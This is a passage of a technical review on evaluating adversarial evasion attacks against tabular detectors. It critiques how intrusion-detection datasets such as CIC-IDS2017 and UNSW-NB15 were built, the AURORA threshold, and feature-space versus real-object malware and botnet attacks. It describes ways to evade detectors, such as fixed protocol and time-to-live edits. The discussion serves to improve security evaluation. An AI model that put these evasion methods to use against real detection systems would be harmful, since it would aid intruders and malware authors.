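The preprint also tests an attacker who has none of the target's training rows, only other rows from the same distribution. The attacks still worked on undefended URL and Lending Club models, so an attacker can manage without the exact training rows. Simonetto and colleagues suggest that this scenario can mimic using one bank's public data to attack another bank. However, a different sample of Lending Club loans still has Lending Club's customers, columns and data errors, so the result doesn't show whether the attack would work on another lender.

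### The case for reusing datasets

Without shared datasets, readers can't tell whether an attack did better because it is stronger or because its data was easier to attack. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues shows that this problem is already common. Reusing datasets also exposes errors. We can see the change in CPGD's results only because the group attacked the same data in 2023 and 2024.

Evidence from image classification offers some reassurance about the risks of reusing datasets. By 2019, researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same few test sets, and many suspected that some of the progress wasn't real. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet,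 but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and improvements in accuracy on the old images tended to come with larger improvements on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that the years of reuse were not the main cause of the drop.

This applies only partly to tabular attacks. It suggests that choosing between methods on the same test rows does less harm than one might fear. Far fewer people have competed on TabularBench's datasets than on ImageNet, which reduces the risk further. But some of the tabular test sets have only a few hundred rows to attack, while ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images.

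The more important difference is that Recht and colleagues drew their new images from the same kind of source as the old ones. The equivalent for Lending Club would be a fresh sample of its loans, with the same columns, rules and ranges. An attack fitted to these properties would easily pass that test, so detecting the fit requires a different dataset.

### A test on held-out datasets

WiDS is the closest CAA has to a held-out dataset, at least for MOEVA, which the group designed three years before using WiDS. MOEVA fooled the WiDS networks on about 30% of the rows they had classified correctly, compared with 63% on URL and 73% on Lending Club. WiDS is also the only dataset on which CAPGD did better than MOEVA against all five networks. This pattern could arise because MOEVA was tailored to other datasets, or because the WiDS networks are harder to fool. MOEVA's success rate was only 32%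 even on CTU, which it was designed for. CAA as a whole still beat every rival on WiDS, and it also worked against some of the networks trained on private bank records in Simonetto's thesis.

A proper test would first freeze the attack's code and settings. Other researchers would then choose new datasets from the same fields and write down the rules without knowing how the attack handles them. This should be fairly easy for URL, since the review lists eight other phishing datasets, though some may lack the column definitions that the rules require. The researchers would train several networks on each dataset, old and new, and run the attack and its rivals with equal computing time and properly chosen settings.

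A drop in the attack's success rate alone would not show tailoring, because the new data might be harder for every attack. It is more useful to compare the drop with those of rival attacks. The table gives invented results, as percentages of correctly classified rows that each attack causes the model to misclassify.

| New attack, old data → new data | Rival, old data → new data | Most likely explanation |
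|---|---|---|
| 70 → 68 | 40 → 41 | The advantage carries over |
| 70 → 45 | 40 → 15 | The new data is harder for both |
| 70 → 42 | 40 → 40 | The new attack is tailored to the old data |
| 70 → 42, then 66 after retuning | 40 → 40 | Only its settings are tailored |

In the third case, the researchers would still need to check how many of the new rows can be altered to fool the model within the rules. They could do this by running a much longer search or by pooling the successes of every attack they have. If the new attack misses many more of these rows than it did on the old data, the attack is at fault. They could then remove its components one at a time to see which no longer help.

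The fourth case matters less for security, because an attacker with enough access to the model could retune the settings too, as Simonetto and colleagues did for CTU in 2021. But a benchmark that runs the attack with fixed settings would overestimate the robustness of models trained on the new data.

The number of new datasets matters more than the number of rows in each, because thousands of extra loans from one lender still describe only that lender. If two attacks were equally good overall, the first would beat the second on any given new dataset about half the time, and on all of five unrelated datasets about 3% of the time. Five datasets are therefore roughly the minimum for a convincing result, and they are enough only if the same attack wins on all five.

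## Simulated network traffic in intrusion detection research

Intrusion detection systems watch a network's traffic and flag attacks, so criminals have good reason to evade them. The traffic in the best-known intrusion detection datasets is simulated. Researchers ran attack tools against their own machines while scripts imitated ordinary users. This leaves traces in the data that are unrelated to how an attack works, and a model can score almost 100% by learning them. An evasion attack on that model then only has to hide those traces.

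### From KDD Cup 1999 to CIC-IDS2017

In the late 1990s, MIT Lincoln Laboratory staged attacks on a test network for DARPA, a US military research agency, and recorded the traffic. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) describes the recordings as the first public, standard data for evaluating network intrusion detection. KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining competition, used a table made from the recordings, with each row summarising one connection.

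The background traffic had no damaged or unusual packets, which real networks always carry. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (2019) lists this "unrealistic cleanness" among the typical defects of such datasets. A detector trained on clean traffic could learn to treat anything unusual as an attack and would then raise constant false alarms on a real network.

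In addition, about three quarters of the table's rows repeated another row, so a model could score well by recognising a few attacks that appeared thousands of times. In 2009, Tavallaee and colleagues removed the repeats and kept fewer of the rows that nearly every model classified correctly. The resulting dataset, NSL-KDD, is smaller and harder to classify, and it separates good models from bad ones more clearly.

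However, NSL-KDD can't be more realistic than its source, because its rows describe the same staged connections, aimed at the operating systems and services of the 1990s. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) audited seven newer datasets and left out both tables because the faults of the original recordings were already well known. Yet the attack papers in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues used NSL-KDD more than any other dataset.

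CIC-IDS2017 was meant to improve on earlier datasets. Over five days in July 2017, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded traffic on a small network while machines on a second network attacked it. Software agents, trained on the network use of real people, produced the benign web, email and file-transfer traffic. According to its *IDS 2017* page, the institute chose the attack types from a 2016 McAfee report on the most common ones. The dataset has about 2.8 million rows, more than 80 columns and 15 classes, one of them benign.

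Each row is a flow, meaning the packets that pass between two machines over one connection within a certain time. The columns record features such as the flow's duration, number of packets and average time between packets. Somebody has to decide where each flow begins and ends and which flows to call attacks, and there were mistakes in both decisions.

### Leftover packets and empty attacks

TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, normally closes a connection only after both sides have sent a closing packet. The institute's software ended the flow at the first closing packet, so the last few packets became a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) found that these leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset, and as much as half of some attack classes.

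The institute labelled flows by address and time. Any flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack was labelled malicious, even if the connection carried no data. For example, two out of three attempts by botnet-infected machines to connect to their controller were refused, and these refused connections are labelled as botnet traffic.

Relabelling can't repair DoS Hulk, the largest attack class in the original data, because the attack itself was faulty. It is supposed to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, but the version the institute used signalled the server to close them.

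Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows from the recorded packets and relabeled the empty attacks as "attempted". Altogether, they changed more than 20% of the data. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the original and corrected versions, counting attempted attacks as benign. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught.

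| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 99% on both versions because the most affected classes are tiny. The cross-site scripting score on the corrected data is based on about seven test rows. The paper's figure of 447,362 attempted attacks is a mistake. The benign class shrank by exactly that number, and the attack classes lost only about 9,100 flows to the new label.

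The botnet result matters most for evasion. In the original data, the random forest recognised botnet traffic by the reset packets that end a refused connection. In the corrected data, the absence of a reset became an important sign of botnet traffic. The same attack algorithm could therefore remove resets to evade detection in the original data and add them in the corrected data. Only the attack on the corrected data would concern a botnet that had reached its controller.

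The corrected version still contained errors. Lanvin and colleagues found in 2022 that the institute had failed to label a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. The scan accounted for 64,185 flows, about 18% of that day's traffic, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024). The recording also contains many duplicate packets, and Pekar and Jozsa removed about 2.6 million of them from a total of 56 million packets.

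Researchers disagree about how much these errors affect detection. Lanvin and colleagues concluded that they significantly affect scores. Pekar and Jozsa trained random forests on five versions of the data, including two they built with different software, and got consistently high scores on all of them. Both findings can be right, because a flexible model can learn the patterns in a faulty dataset as easily as those in a sound one. Pekar and Jozsa point out that a high score can hide the faults.

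An attack can exploit faults in a dataset that detection scores don't reveal. The original data has negative values in columns such as flow duration. A benchmark that takes each column's permitted range from the data, as TabularBench does for Lending Club, would let an attacker create a connection with a negative duration. The first correction left some flows with more than 100 closing or reset packets, which would also widen the permitted ranges for those packet counts.

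### How the test environment gives attacks away

Correcting labels doesn't change how a dataset's creators staged the traffic. Flood and colleagues examined the recorded packets behind more than 65 attack classes in seven datasets, including CTU-13, the source of TabularBench's botnet rows. In every dataset, they found features of the test environment that distinguish attacks from benign traffic, which a model can learn to use as shortcuts.

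In UNSW-NB15, made in 2015 with a commercial traffic generator, the time-to-live and protocol columns alone separate attacks from benign flows with 98% accuracy. Time-to-live is a number in every packet that each router along the way reduces by one. Operating systems start it at different values, and the machines under attack ran a different mix of operating systems from those receiving benign traffic.

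In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack requested the same default web page, so about 97% of the server's replies to these attacks were roughly 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurs in the benign traffic. A detector can therefore flag these attacks by recognising the page, without learning how the attacks behave. Flood and colleagues trained a random forest on three inputs per flow and matched the accuracy of a published neural network that used 100.

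A single column can be enough to identify an attack in one dataset but may be useless in another. In the 2018 successor to CIC-IDS2017, the sender's initial advertised TCP window (how much data it is ready to receive) identifies DoS Hulk almost perfectly. In the 2017 data, a random forest trained on the same column missed every Hulk flow. If the column reflected how Hulk works, it should have been useful in both datasets.

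Flood and colleagues also tested how a shortcut affects the evaluation of an attack. On UNSW-NB15, AJSMA, an evasion attack designed to respect constraints on network data, always fooled the neural network it was computed on. It fooled other networks 79% of the time on average and decision trees 17% of the time. Flood and colleagues replaced AJSMA with a few fixed edits. They changed the protocol of every attack flow to UDP, adjusted the round-trip time to match, and copied the time-to-live values of benign traffic. These edits fooled every model they tried, every time, without any knowledge of the model.

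AJSMA's constraints allow these edits, although many real attacks can't simply switch protocol. Flood and colleagues could not reproduce the original test exactly, but they didn't need to, because if a few fixed edits achieve a perfect score, the dataset can't show whether one sophisticated attack is better than another.

Shortcuts also make robustness scores arbitrary. Suppose every staged attack has a value of 10 in some column and every benign flow has a value above 90. Decision boundaries at 20 and 80 both classify every row correctly, but an attack has to raise its value by just over 10 to evade the first and just over 70 to evade the second. The data provide no basis for choosing between these boundaries, so the robustness score mostly reflects where training happened to place the boundary.

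Gaps like this are common. In *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022) examined 67 attack classes in five datasets and found that nearly all of them hardly overlapped with benign traffic, although a real intruder tries to make an attack look benign. In 41 of the classes, at least one fault in the labelling, the attack or the simulation affected most of the flows.

As with leaked columns, a shortcut can make a detector look very weak or very robust, depending on whether the attacker may edit the column it relies on. Researchers can check for shortcuts before running any adversarial attack by training a small model on each column separately. Flood and colleagues also suggest changing influential columns without guidance from the model. If these changes quickly ruin detection while leaving the network attack's purpose intact, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

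### Robust detectors that miss new attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026), Zaro used corrected CIC-IDS2017 data to test whether a detector that withstands altered versions of known attacks will also catch new kinds of attack. Zaro had planned to use the altered versions as a substitute for new attacks, with a few held-out attack types as a check. The check failed, so Zaro made the mismatch between the altered and held-out attacks the subject of the study.

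The data came from a further corrected release by Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. Zaro removed addresses, ports and timestamps so that models could not memorise who attacked and when, which left 82 numerical columns.

Zaro also removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows. Almost all were exact duplicates, and 28 had values that appeared under conflicting labels. Port scans shrank to 7,695 flows, from about 159,000 in the version by Engelen and colleagues, because a scan repeatedly sends nearly identical packets. Zaro dropped two classes that were too small to evaluate, with 36 and 11 flows. The remaining attacks formed six families, including botnet traffic and password guessing.

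The attacker could change 42 columns, chosen to reflect what an attacker's machine sends and when. Server replies and protocol fields stayed fixed. The largest budget in the main comparison, 0.2 on a rescaled logarithmic scale, let the value in a typical column roughly double. Zaro set every detector to raise false alarms on about 1% of benign flows and repeated the experiment five times with different samples. Zaro imitated a new attack by retraining each detector without one attack family and then testing it on that family. The table shows the average share of attacks caught.

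| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, altered | Families left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Random forest and XGBoost look equally robust, but one caught almost twice as many unseen attacks as the other. Distributed denial of service was the only attack family that every detector caught without training on it, and it resembles the ordinary denial-of-service attacks still in the training data. Results could also change completely between samples. FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The botnet and web-attack test sets are small, but the last two columns still differ by 24 to 66 percentage points when those sets are left out of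 the average.

Zaro tested a sample of flows with an exact solver, which can prove that no permitted change evades the detector. At a budget of 0.2, the solver confirmed a detection rate of at least 99.8% for both tree models, so their robustness is not the result of a weak attack. TabularBench has no such proof for its malware networks.

A proof covers only the changes that the threat model permits. Zaro suspects, but did not test, that the trees rely on server replies and other columns that the attacker cannot change. The size of the 11,595-byte web page is an obvious candidate. If the trees use it to recognise denial-of-service attacks, they would lose some robustness on a site with many pages. Retraining them without the reply columns would be a simple test.

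Zaro also found that between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke an arithmetic rule, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. Enforcing eight of these rules changed the worst-case results by less than four points. On the phishing data in TabularBench, however, respecting the rules changed which model looked best. Because the effect of constraints can differ between datasets, it is worth measuring on each one.

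How the data was split mattered more. In the main experiment, flows from the same attack session could fall in both the training and test sets. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the rest, the convolutional network's detection of altered attacks fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, and false alarms rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. A detector can therefore begin to go out of date within a week of recordings.

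Zaro repeated the main experiment with three of the detectors on a corrected version of the 2018 dataset. All three again did better against altered attacks than unseen ones, by 16 to 68 points. This dataset comes from the same institute as the one in the main experiment and has a similar design, so it is only partly independent. Still, the result means that a robustness score describes only how a detector handles variations on a few known attack tools, and a company worried about unfamiliar attacks needs a separate test.

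### A plausibility limit that depends on units

AURORA, the tool that Silva and colleagues used for the robustness scores described earlier, deals with unrealistic changes differently. It measures how far each altered row has moved and discounts successes that have moved too far. The limit is

threshold = 2C + Σ |median(Xⱼ)|,

where C is the number of categorical columns and Xⱼ contains the unaltered values of numerical column j. The distance combines the straight-line distance across the rescaled numerical columns with 2 for each changed category.

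A success within the threshold T counts in full. If the distance exceeds T by x, the weight falls steadily to 10% as x grows to T. For larger x, the weight is T/(20(x − T/2)), which approaches zero.

An invented dataset has two categorical columns and two numerical ones. The median flow sends 500 bytes, and its longest gap between packets is 10 milliseconds. Both numerical columns have a minimum of zero, and their maximums are 1,000,000 bytes and 10,000 milliseconds. An attack raises the bytes sent from 500 to 900,500 and changes nothing else. The table shows how AURORA's formula would treat this row under three scalings. The third uses column means of 5,000 bytes and 100 milliseconds, and standard deviations of 20,000 bytes and 500 milliseconds.

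| Scaling of the numerical columns | Threshold | Distance moved | Weight of the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bytes and milliseconds) | 514 | 900,000 | 0.003% |
| From 0 to 1 | 4.0015 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Standard deviations from the mean | 4.405 | 45 | 0.6% |

Depending on the scaling, the same change to the same flow is either perfectly plausible or almost completely implausible. AURORA rescales numerical columns, so the first line is only for comparison, but the other two scalings are both standard choices. With the 0-to-1 scaling, an attacker could move both numerical columns from one extreme to the other and also change a category without reaching the threshold.

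A limit on changes should depend on how much a column's values vary, but the median only describes where they lie. Subtracting each column's median from its values would reduce the second part of the threshold to zero without changing any distance between rows. The interquartile range would be a better basis because it scales with the distances and doesn't change when the zero point moves.

On GeNIS, the dataset that Silva and colleagues used, the reported thresholds are between 4.02 and 4.07. With two categorical columns, the first part of the formula contributes 4, so the numerical columns hardly affect the threshold. A row also moves a distance of exactly 4 when both categories change.

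The formula therefore always allows an attack to change every category, however strange the resulting combination. The typical row altered by the constrained HopSkipJump attack moved by 4.0, which suggests that the attack changed both the protocol and the state of the connection. Some combinations of the two are impossible. For instance, a UDP flow can't end in a reset, because resets are part of TCP, but AURORA would give such a row full weight if its numeric features had barely changed.

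AURORA was right to discount the unconstrained attacks, but a simple check for valid categories would also have caught the impossible rows those attacks produced. For rows that pass such a check, the threshold is weak evidence of whether the traffic could exist, and researchers should not compare AURORA scores between datasets with different scaling.

### The case for staging, and the alternatives

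Researchers have good reasons to simulate network traffic. Real recordings can reveal what people read and whom they write to, so network owners rarely release them. *Pillars of Sand* gives privacy as the main reason for the shortage of training data. Real recordings are also hard to label, because someone has to decide which flows were attacks. Researchers who launch the attacks themselves know when they happened and where they came from, but the errors in CIC-IDS2017 show that the labels still have to be checked row by row.

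Real traffic also goes out of date, as new services change normal use and intruders adapt. A genuine recording from 1998 would be about as useful today as the staged one. CIC-IDS2017 is more than nine years old, and its list of common attacks is older still. Staging has an advantage here because a laboratory can run a new attack as soon as the tool appears.

Some public datasets do contain real traffic, and *Pillars of Sand* names two for future study, UGR'16 and MAWILab. UGR'16 comes from a Spanish internet provider, and its creators added their own attacks to get reliable labels. MAWILab labels traffic from a link between Japan and the United States by combining several automatic detectors. Any attack that evaded all those detectors is therefore labeled as normal traffic, which is a serious weakness for research on evasion.

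Newer staged datasets cover more kinds of network, including household and industrial devices, but may repeat the mistakes of older ones. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) found artifacts tied to addresses and recording times in a modern dataset of connected devices. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* cites earlier work showing that most datasets come from narrow settings, such as academic networks, and often don't represent commercial or industrial networks.

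A more promising option is to publish a tool for generating traffic instead of a single recording. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* presents ID2T, which inserts artificial attacks into a recording that the user supplies. A bank could use ID2T to test detectors against its own background traffic without releasing that traffic, but outsiders could not check the results.

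Flood and colleagues addressed the problem of the single web page with another generator, DetGen. They ran a denial-of-service attack under 60 combinations of page size (1 to 10 megabytes) and connection speed. In the DoS Hulk class of CIC-IDS2017, 98% of sampled pairs of flows in the most uniform group were practically identical, compared with 62% in the new traffic. Researchers can train a detector on some of the 60 combinations and attack it on the others. A detector that has only memorised the size of one page will fail on those even before the evasion attack begins.

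## Whether results in a feature table hold for real programs and traffic

With a generator such as DetGen, researchers change the traffic itself and see how the columns change. Most attacks on tabular models change the columns directly, usually without anyone checking whether a real program or connection could produce the new row.

Editing rows takes so much less work than editing objects that engineers would also like to use it for defence, by training detectors on altered rows. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether this protects a detector against altered objects that still work. Their study, which appeared online in February 2022 and at IEEE S&P, a security conference, in 2023, covers text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. Training on altered rows gave complete protection for botnet traffic, some for text and none for malware.

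### What makes an altered row real

An altered row is possible in practice if a working program or real network traffic can produce it. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions that such a program or traffic must meet, and a feature table provides little evidence about any of them.

| Condition | How researchers can check it | What the table alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can make the change | Apply only edits that the attacker has available | Whether fixed columns stayed fixed |
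| The object still works | Run the original and altered objects through the same tests | Nothing |
| The object looks plausible | Ask an expert to inspect it | Whether its values are unusual |
| The change survives preprocessing | Run the preprocessing and see whether it removes the change | Nothing |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count an altered program as still working if it passes a set of tests. A program can therefore pass even if it is broken in ways the tests don't cover. According to *DroidBreaker*, a 2026 paper on Android malware, earlier studies overestimated their success rates because they checked only that the altered apps would install and run at a basic level.

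Changing an object also tends to change more columns than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as η. If the attacker wants to add δ to the row x, the altered object z′ actually has the row

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

Suppose an attack adds 3,000 to the bytes-sent value in a row of flow data. On a real network, sending those bytes takes at least two more packets, the other machine acknowledges them, and the connection may last longer. These side effects change other features in the row, which can move it back across the decision boundary. A feasibility constraint can keep the byte and packet counts consistent, but it can't capture how a particular server will respond.

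### Cheap examples and working ones

On the malware data, PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a row, while the attack on actual files took 45 seconds, partly because it ran each altered file to check that it still worked. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained some models on quickly generated examples and others on the same number of realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack against all of them.

In the text experiments, the easy-to-generate examples contained misspelled words, and the realistic ones replaced words with synonyms. On film reviews, training on the misspelled examples raised a language model's accuracy under the synonym attack from 5.5% to 9.3%, while training on the synonym examples raised it to 17.7%. Training on four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap.

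### Botnet traffic: complete protection, with a caveat

The botnet data comes from CTU-13. For each of three botnets, the team trained a neural network on some recordings and tested it on others. The largest set, Neris, seems to be the same data as TabularBench's CTU. PGD generated examples with little compute, but none satisfied the known rules of the data. The realistic attack was FENCE, by Chernikova and Oprea, which updates related columns together so that every row satisfies the rules.

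The table shows the share of attacked botnet rows that each network still caught, and its ROC AUC on unaltered data.

| Botnet | Caught, ordinary training | Caught, PGD training | Caught, FENCE training | ROC AUC (ordinary, PGD, FENCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.975, 0.973, 0.966 |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.635, 0.635, 0.596 |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.800, 0.788, 0.719 |

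Training on impossible rows worked as well as training on FENCE's rows and reduced ordinary performance less. Neris provides the best evidence because its network was initially accurate but had no resistance to FENCE. The Rbot result is weaker evidence because that network could barely tell botnet traffic from normal traffic, and its 100% figure ignores false alarms.

However, FENCE also edits rows, not traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack on botnet traffic itself. They count FENCE as realistic because its design should allow each row to be turned back into traffic, but they did not rebuild any traffic to check. The experiment therefore shows that rows that break the rules can protect a model against rows that obey them, but not that either kind protects against a working botnet.

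### Malware: no protection, even from rows that obey the rules

For the malware experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues took real Windows programs from an earlier study, 8,792 malicious and 8,792 harmless, and extracted 24,222 features from each. Half of the harmless programs were packed, meaning their contents were compressed or encrypted. Malware is often packed too, so without packed harmless programs a model could learn to detect packing instead of malware.

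The team retrained a random forest detector with altered versions of 1,500 malicious programs, using one attack at a time. They then used AIMED, which alters program files and keeps only those that still run, to attack files that the detector had originally caught (1,069 for the version without retraining).

| Examples added to the training data | Share obeying the known rules | Malware caught under AIMED |
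|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 76.3% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.8% |
| MOEVA, ignoring the rules | 2% | 75.4% |
| MOEVA, following the rules | 100% | 75.8% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.2% |

With about 1,069 files, the margin of error around 76% is roughly 2.6 points, so the first four results are practically the same. Only training on altered files helped. Raising the number of examples that take little compute to generate from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

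The MOEVA result matters most for research on tabular models, where the later review by Dyrmishi and colleagues credited 44 of 53 papers with enforcing constraints. Every row from the constrained version of MOEVA obeyed the known rules, yet training on those rows was no better than doing nothing. Some of the rows may still match working programs, but obeying the rules did not lead MOEVA to the weaknesses that the attack on files exploited.

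### Why the two cases differ

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction and size of the changes. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes to a row point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They measured size by dividing the distance each example moved by the distance to the nearest unaltered row that the model correctly placed in the attacker's target class.

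| Data | Cosine similarity of PGD to the realistic attack | Relative size, PGD | Relative size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

On Neris, PGD and FENCE also changed the same column the most, the number of bytes sent through one port. On the malware data, the attacks had much less in common. PGD altered nearly every column slightly, while MOEVA altered only a small group. AIMED's edits changed 266 columns for every program, which shows how many columns a change to a real object can affect.

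The figure of 42.26 probably exaggerates the typical gap. The paper reports a standard deviation of 629 for the constrained version of MOEVA and zero for AIMED. But constrained MOEVA's distances average 0.02, and a few thousand distances with that average can't vary so much. The 629 almost certainly belongs to AIMED, which would mean that a few extreme files pulled its average up.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out other causes. The botnet neural networks trained on fresh altered rows throughout, while the random forest was retrained once. The team also had to make the PGD examples on a separate neural network, because a random forest has no gradient. The malware examples that took little compute made much smaller changes than the real ones. A fairer test would make the changes equally large and see whether those examples still failed.

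The data may also have made the botnet case easy. If one column largely separates the classes by itself, almost any attack will change that column, and training against one attack will protect against others. Flood and colleagues found such columns in every dataset they examined, including CTU-13. The botnet result may therefore reflect how the traffic was recorded more than how botnets behave.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, they won't help with any computing budget. This conclusion is too strong, because the researchers varied the number of examples but not the size of the examples.

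### What later studies found

The comparison is more than four years old, and most later evidence on malware is consistent with it. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, 2022) retrained Android malware detectors on altered rows and found them less effective, or completely ineffective, against altered apps. But retraining on one kind of altered app sometimes helped against other kinds.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training detectors against PGD did not reliably protect them from changes to real program files, and that training on changed files gave no protection against PGD. The paper concludes that robustness is a property of a "model-threat pairing" and not of the model alone. The detectors take programs as images, so the paper supports the result for tables only indirectly.

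In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, revised November 2025), Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues varied the data, columns, model and training settings for Android malware detectors. They found that realistic examples help to preserve clean accuracy but make a detector more robust only under some conditions. Contrary to some earlier studies, they also found that adding more examples can help. A result from one random forest may therefore not hold for other models.

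Training on realistic changes can still work very well. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, studied a commercial antivirus product's model, which takes as input reports of how a program behaves when it runs. They trained it only on changes that a working program could make, and the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0% within a few rounds. The 0% applies to the changes they defined, so an attacker who found another kind might still succeed.

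It may also be easier to train on altered rows but keep the attack from changing the columns tied to malicious function. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found that models trained on altered rows could be weak against real attacks, but that most of the weakness disappeared under this restriction. MOEVA's rules in the 2023 comparison came mainly from the file format and from patterns in the files, and they fixed only 141 of the 24,222 columns. That may be why they helped so little. Identifying the columns a program needs to function requires access to the program.

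None of these studies retests the botnet result, which still needs someone to alter real traffic.

### Ask for the objects and the extraction code

If a table is published without its source objects, or without the code that turned them into columns, researchers can't use it to show that a real object could produce an altered row. They can check the row against known rules, but as the malware case shows, a row can pass every rule and still be a poor guide to real attacks.

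| What the dataset includes | What researchers can do |
|---|---|
| Table only | Check altered rows against documented rules |
| Table and extraction code | Work out exactly how columns depend on each other, and test objects from elsewhere |
| Table and source objects | Alter an object, but only guess at the row it would have had |
| All three | Alter an object, confirm that it works and compute its row |

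The feature-extraction code matters even when the original programs or traffic are available. The leftover flows in CIC-IDS2017, for example, came from the institute's software, not from the traffic. Someone who altered the recorded traffic and used different software would get different rows, and could mistake the difference for an effect of the attack. The extraction code may also be the best place for a defence. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that general-purpose models can't exploit the structure of program files, so the code that chooses and computes the columns should handle adversarial examples.

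Recent papers still report results that can't be confirmed from a feature table alone. *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) used data on about 100,000 Android apps and found that PGD with a budget of 0.10 reduced its models' F1 scores by 68% to 84%. If a column records as 0 or 1 whether an app has some property, no real app can have a value of 0.1 in that column.

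Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest using EMBER2018, a later release of EMBER. FGSM succeeded 52.9% of the time and PGD 45.2%. Both attacks change numbers in the feature table, so these rates may include altered rows that no working file could produce. If those rows were excluded, the order of the two attacks might change. Researchers could check this if they can get the files elsewhere, since EMBER's creators published the columns, the extraction code and an identifying hash for each file, but not the files.

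Dataset creators have good reasons to withhold source objects. Malware is dangerous to distribute, harmless programs are often copyrighted, and network recordings raise privacy problems. But these problems don't always prevent sharing. Pierazzi and colleagues, for example, gave other researchers access to their code and data through a private repository. Creators who can't share any objects could alter some themselves and publish the rows from before and after, which would at least show outsiders which columns change together and by how much.

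Attackers can sometimes reach a deployed system only by submitting real objects, such as files. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested Gmail's malware classifier, which takes files as input rather than rows of a feature table. The classifier relies partly on a single neural network, and adversarial files made for other models could fool it. A fairly simple defence made the system 75% more robust.

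The requirement is easier to meet for a loan application, where the applicant types much of the row into a form, than for card payments, where a bank computes many columns from earlier transactions.

### The worst-case argument

Defenders of feature-space tests can reply that the tests give a useful worst case even without real objects. An attacker who edits rows directly has more freedom than one who has to keep a program working, so a model that withstands the first should also withstand the second.

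Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can succeed only if some change to its row, within the feasibility constraints, also succeeds. If no such change exists, the object is safe. But a successful change to a row doesn't guarantee a successful attack on the object, because the changed row may not correspond to any real object. It would guarantee one if the attacker could set every column to any permitted value, which is roughly true of the pixels in an image but not of the columns that describe a program.

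The proof helps only if the constraints allow everything that a real change can do to a row, including its side effects. A small budget can easily violate this condition. In the malware experiment, the largest changes made by PGD were much smaller than the largest made by AIMED, so surviving PGD would have been little evidence that a model could survive AIMED. The same doubt applies to TabularBench's malware networks, which looked almost immune within a fixed budget.

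Freezing columns can break it too. Zaro's proof of robustness, for example, doesn't cover attack traffic that changes the server's replies.

The search must also be thorough enough to find a successful change if one exists. An exact solver meets this condition, but a failed attack may have missed such a change, even with full access to the model. Bostani and colleagues list four common mistakes in evaluating robustness, one of which is the belief that an attacker with perfect knowledge represents the worst case.

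When these conditions hold, a good score in the table is reassuring. A bad score is harder to interpret, as a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors shows. ELSA, a European research project on AI security, organised the competition and supplied the datasets and evaluation code. In one track, the attacker knew which features the detector used and could change up to 100 entries in an app's row. In another, the attacker lacked that knowledge and had to alter the app itself, again changing at most 100 features. Both tracks used the same 1,250 malicious apps, and detectors could flag at most 1% of harmless apps.

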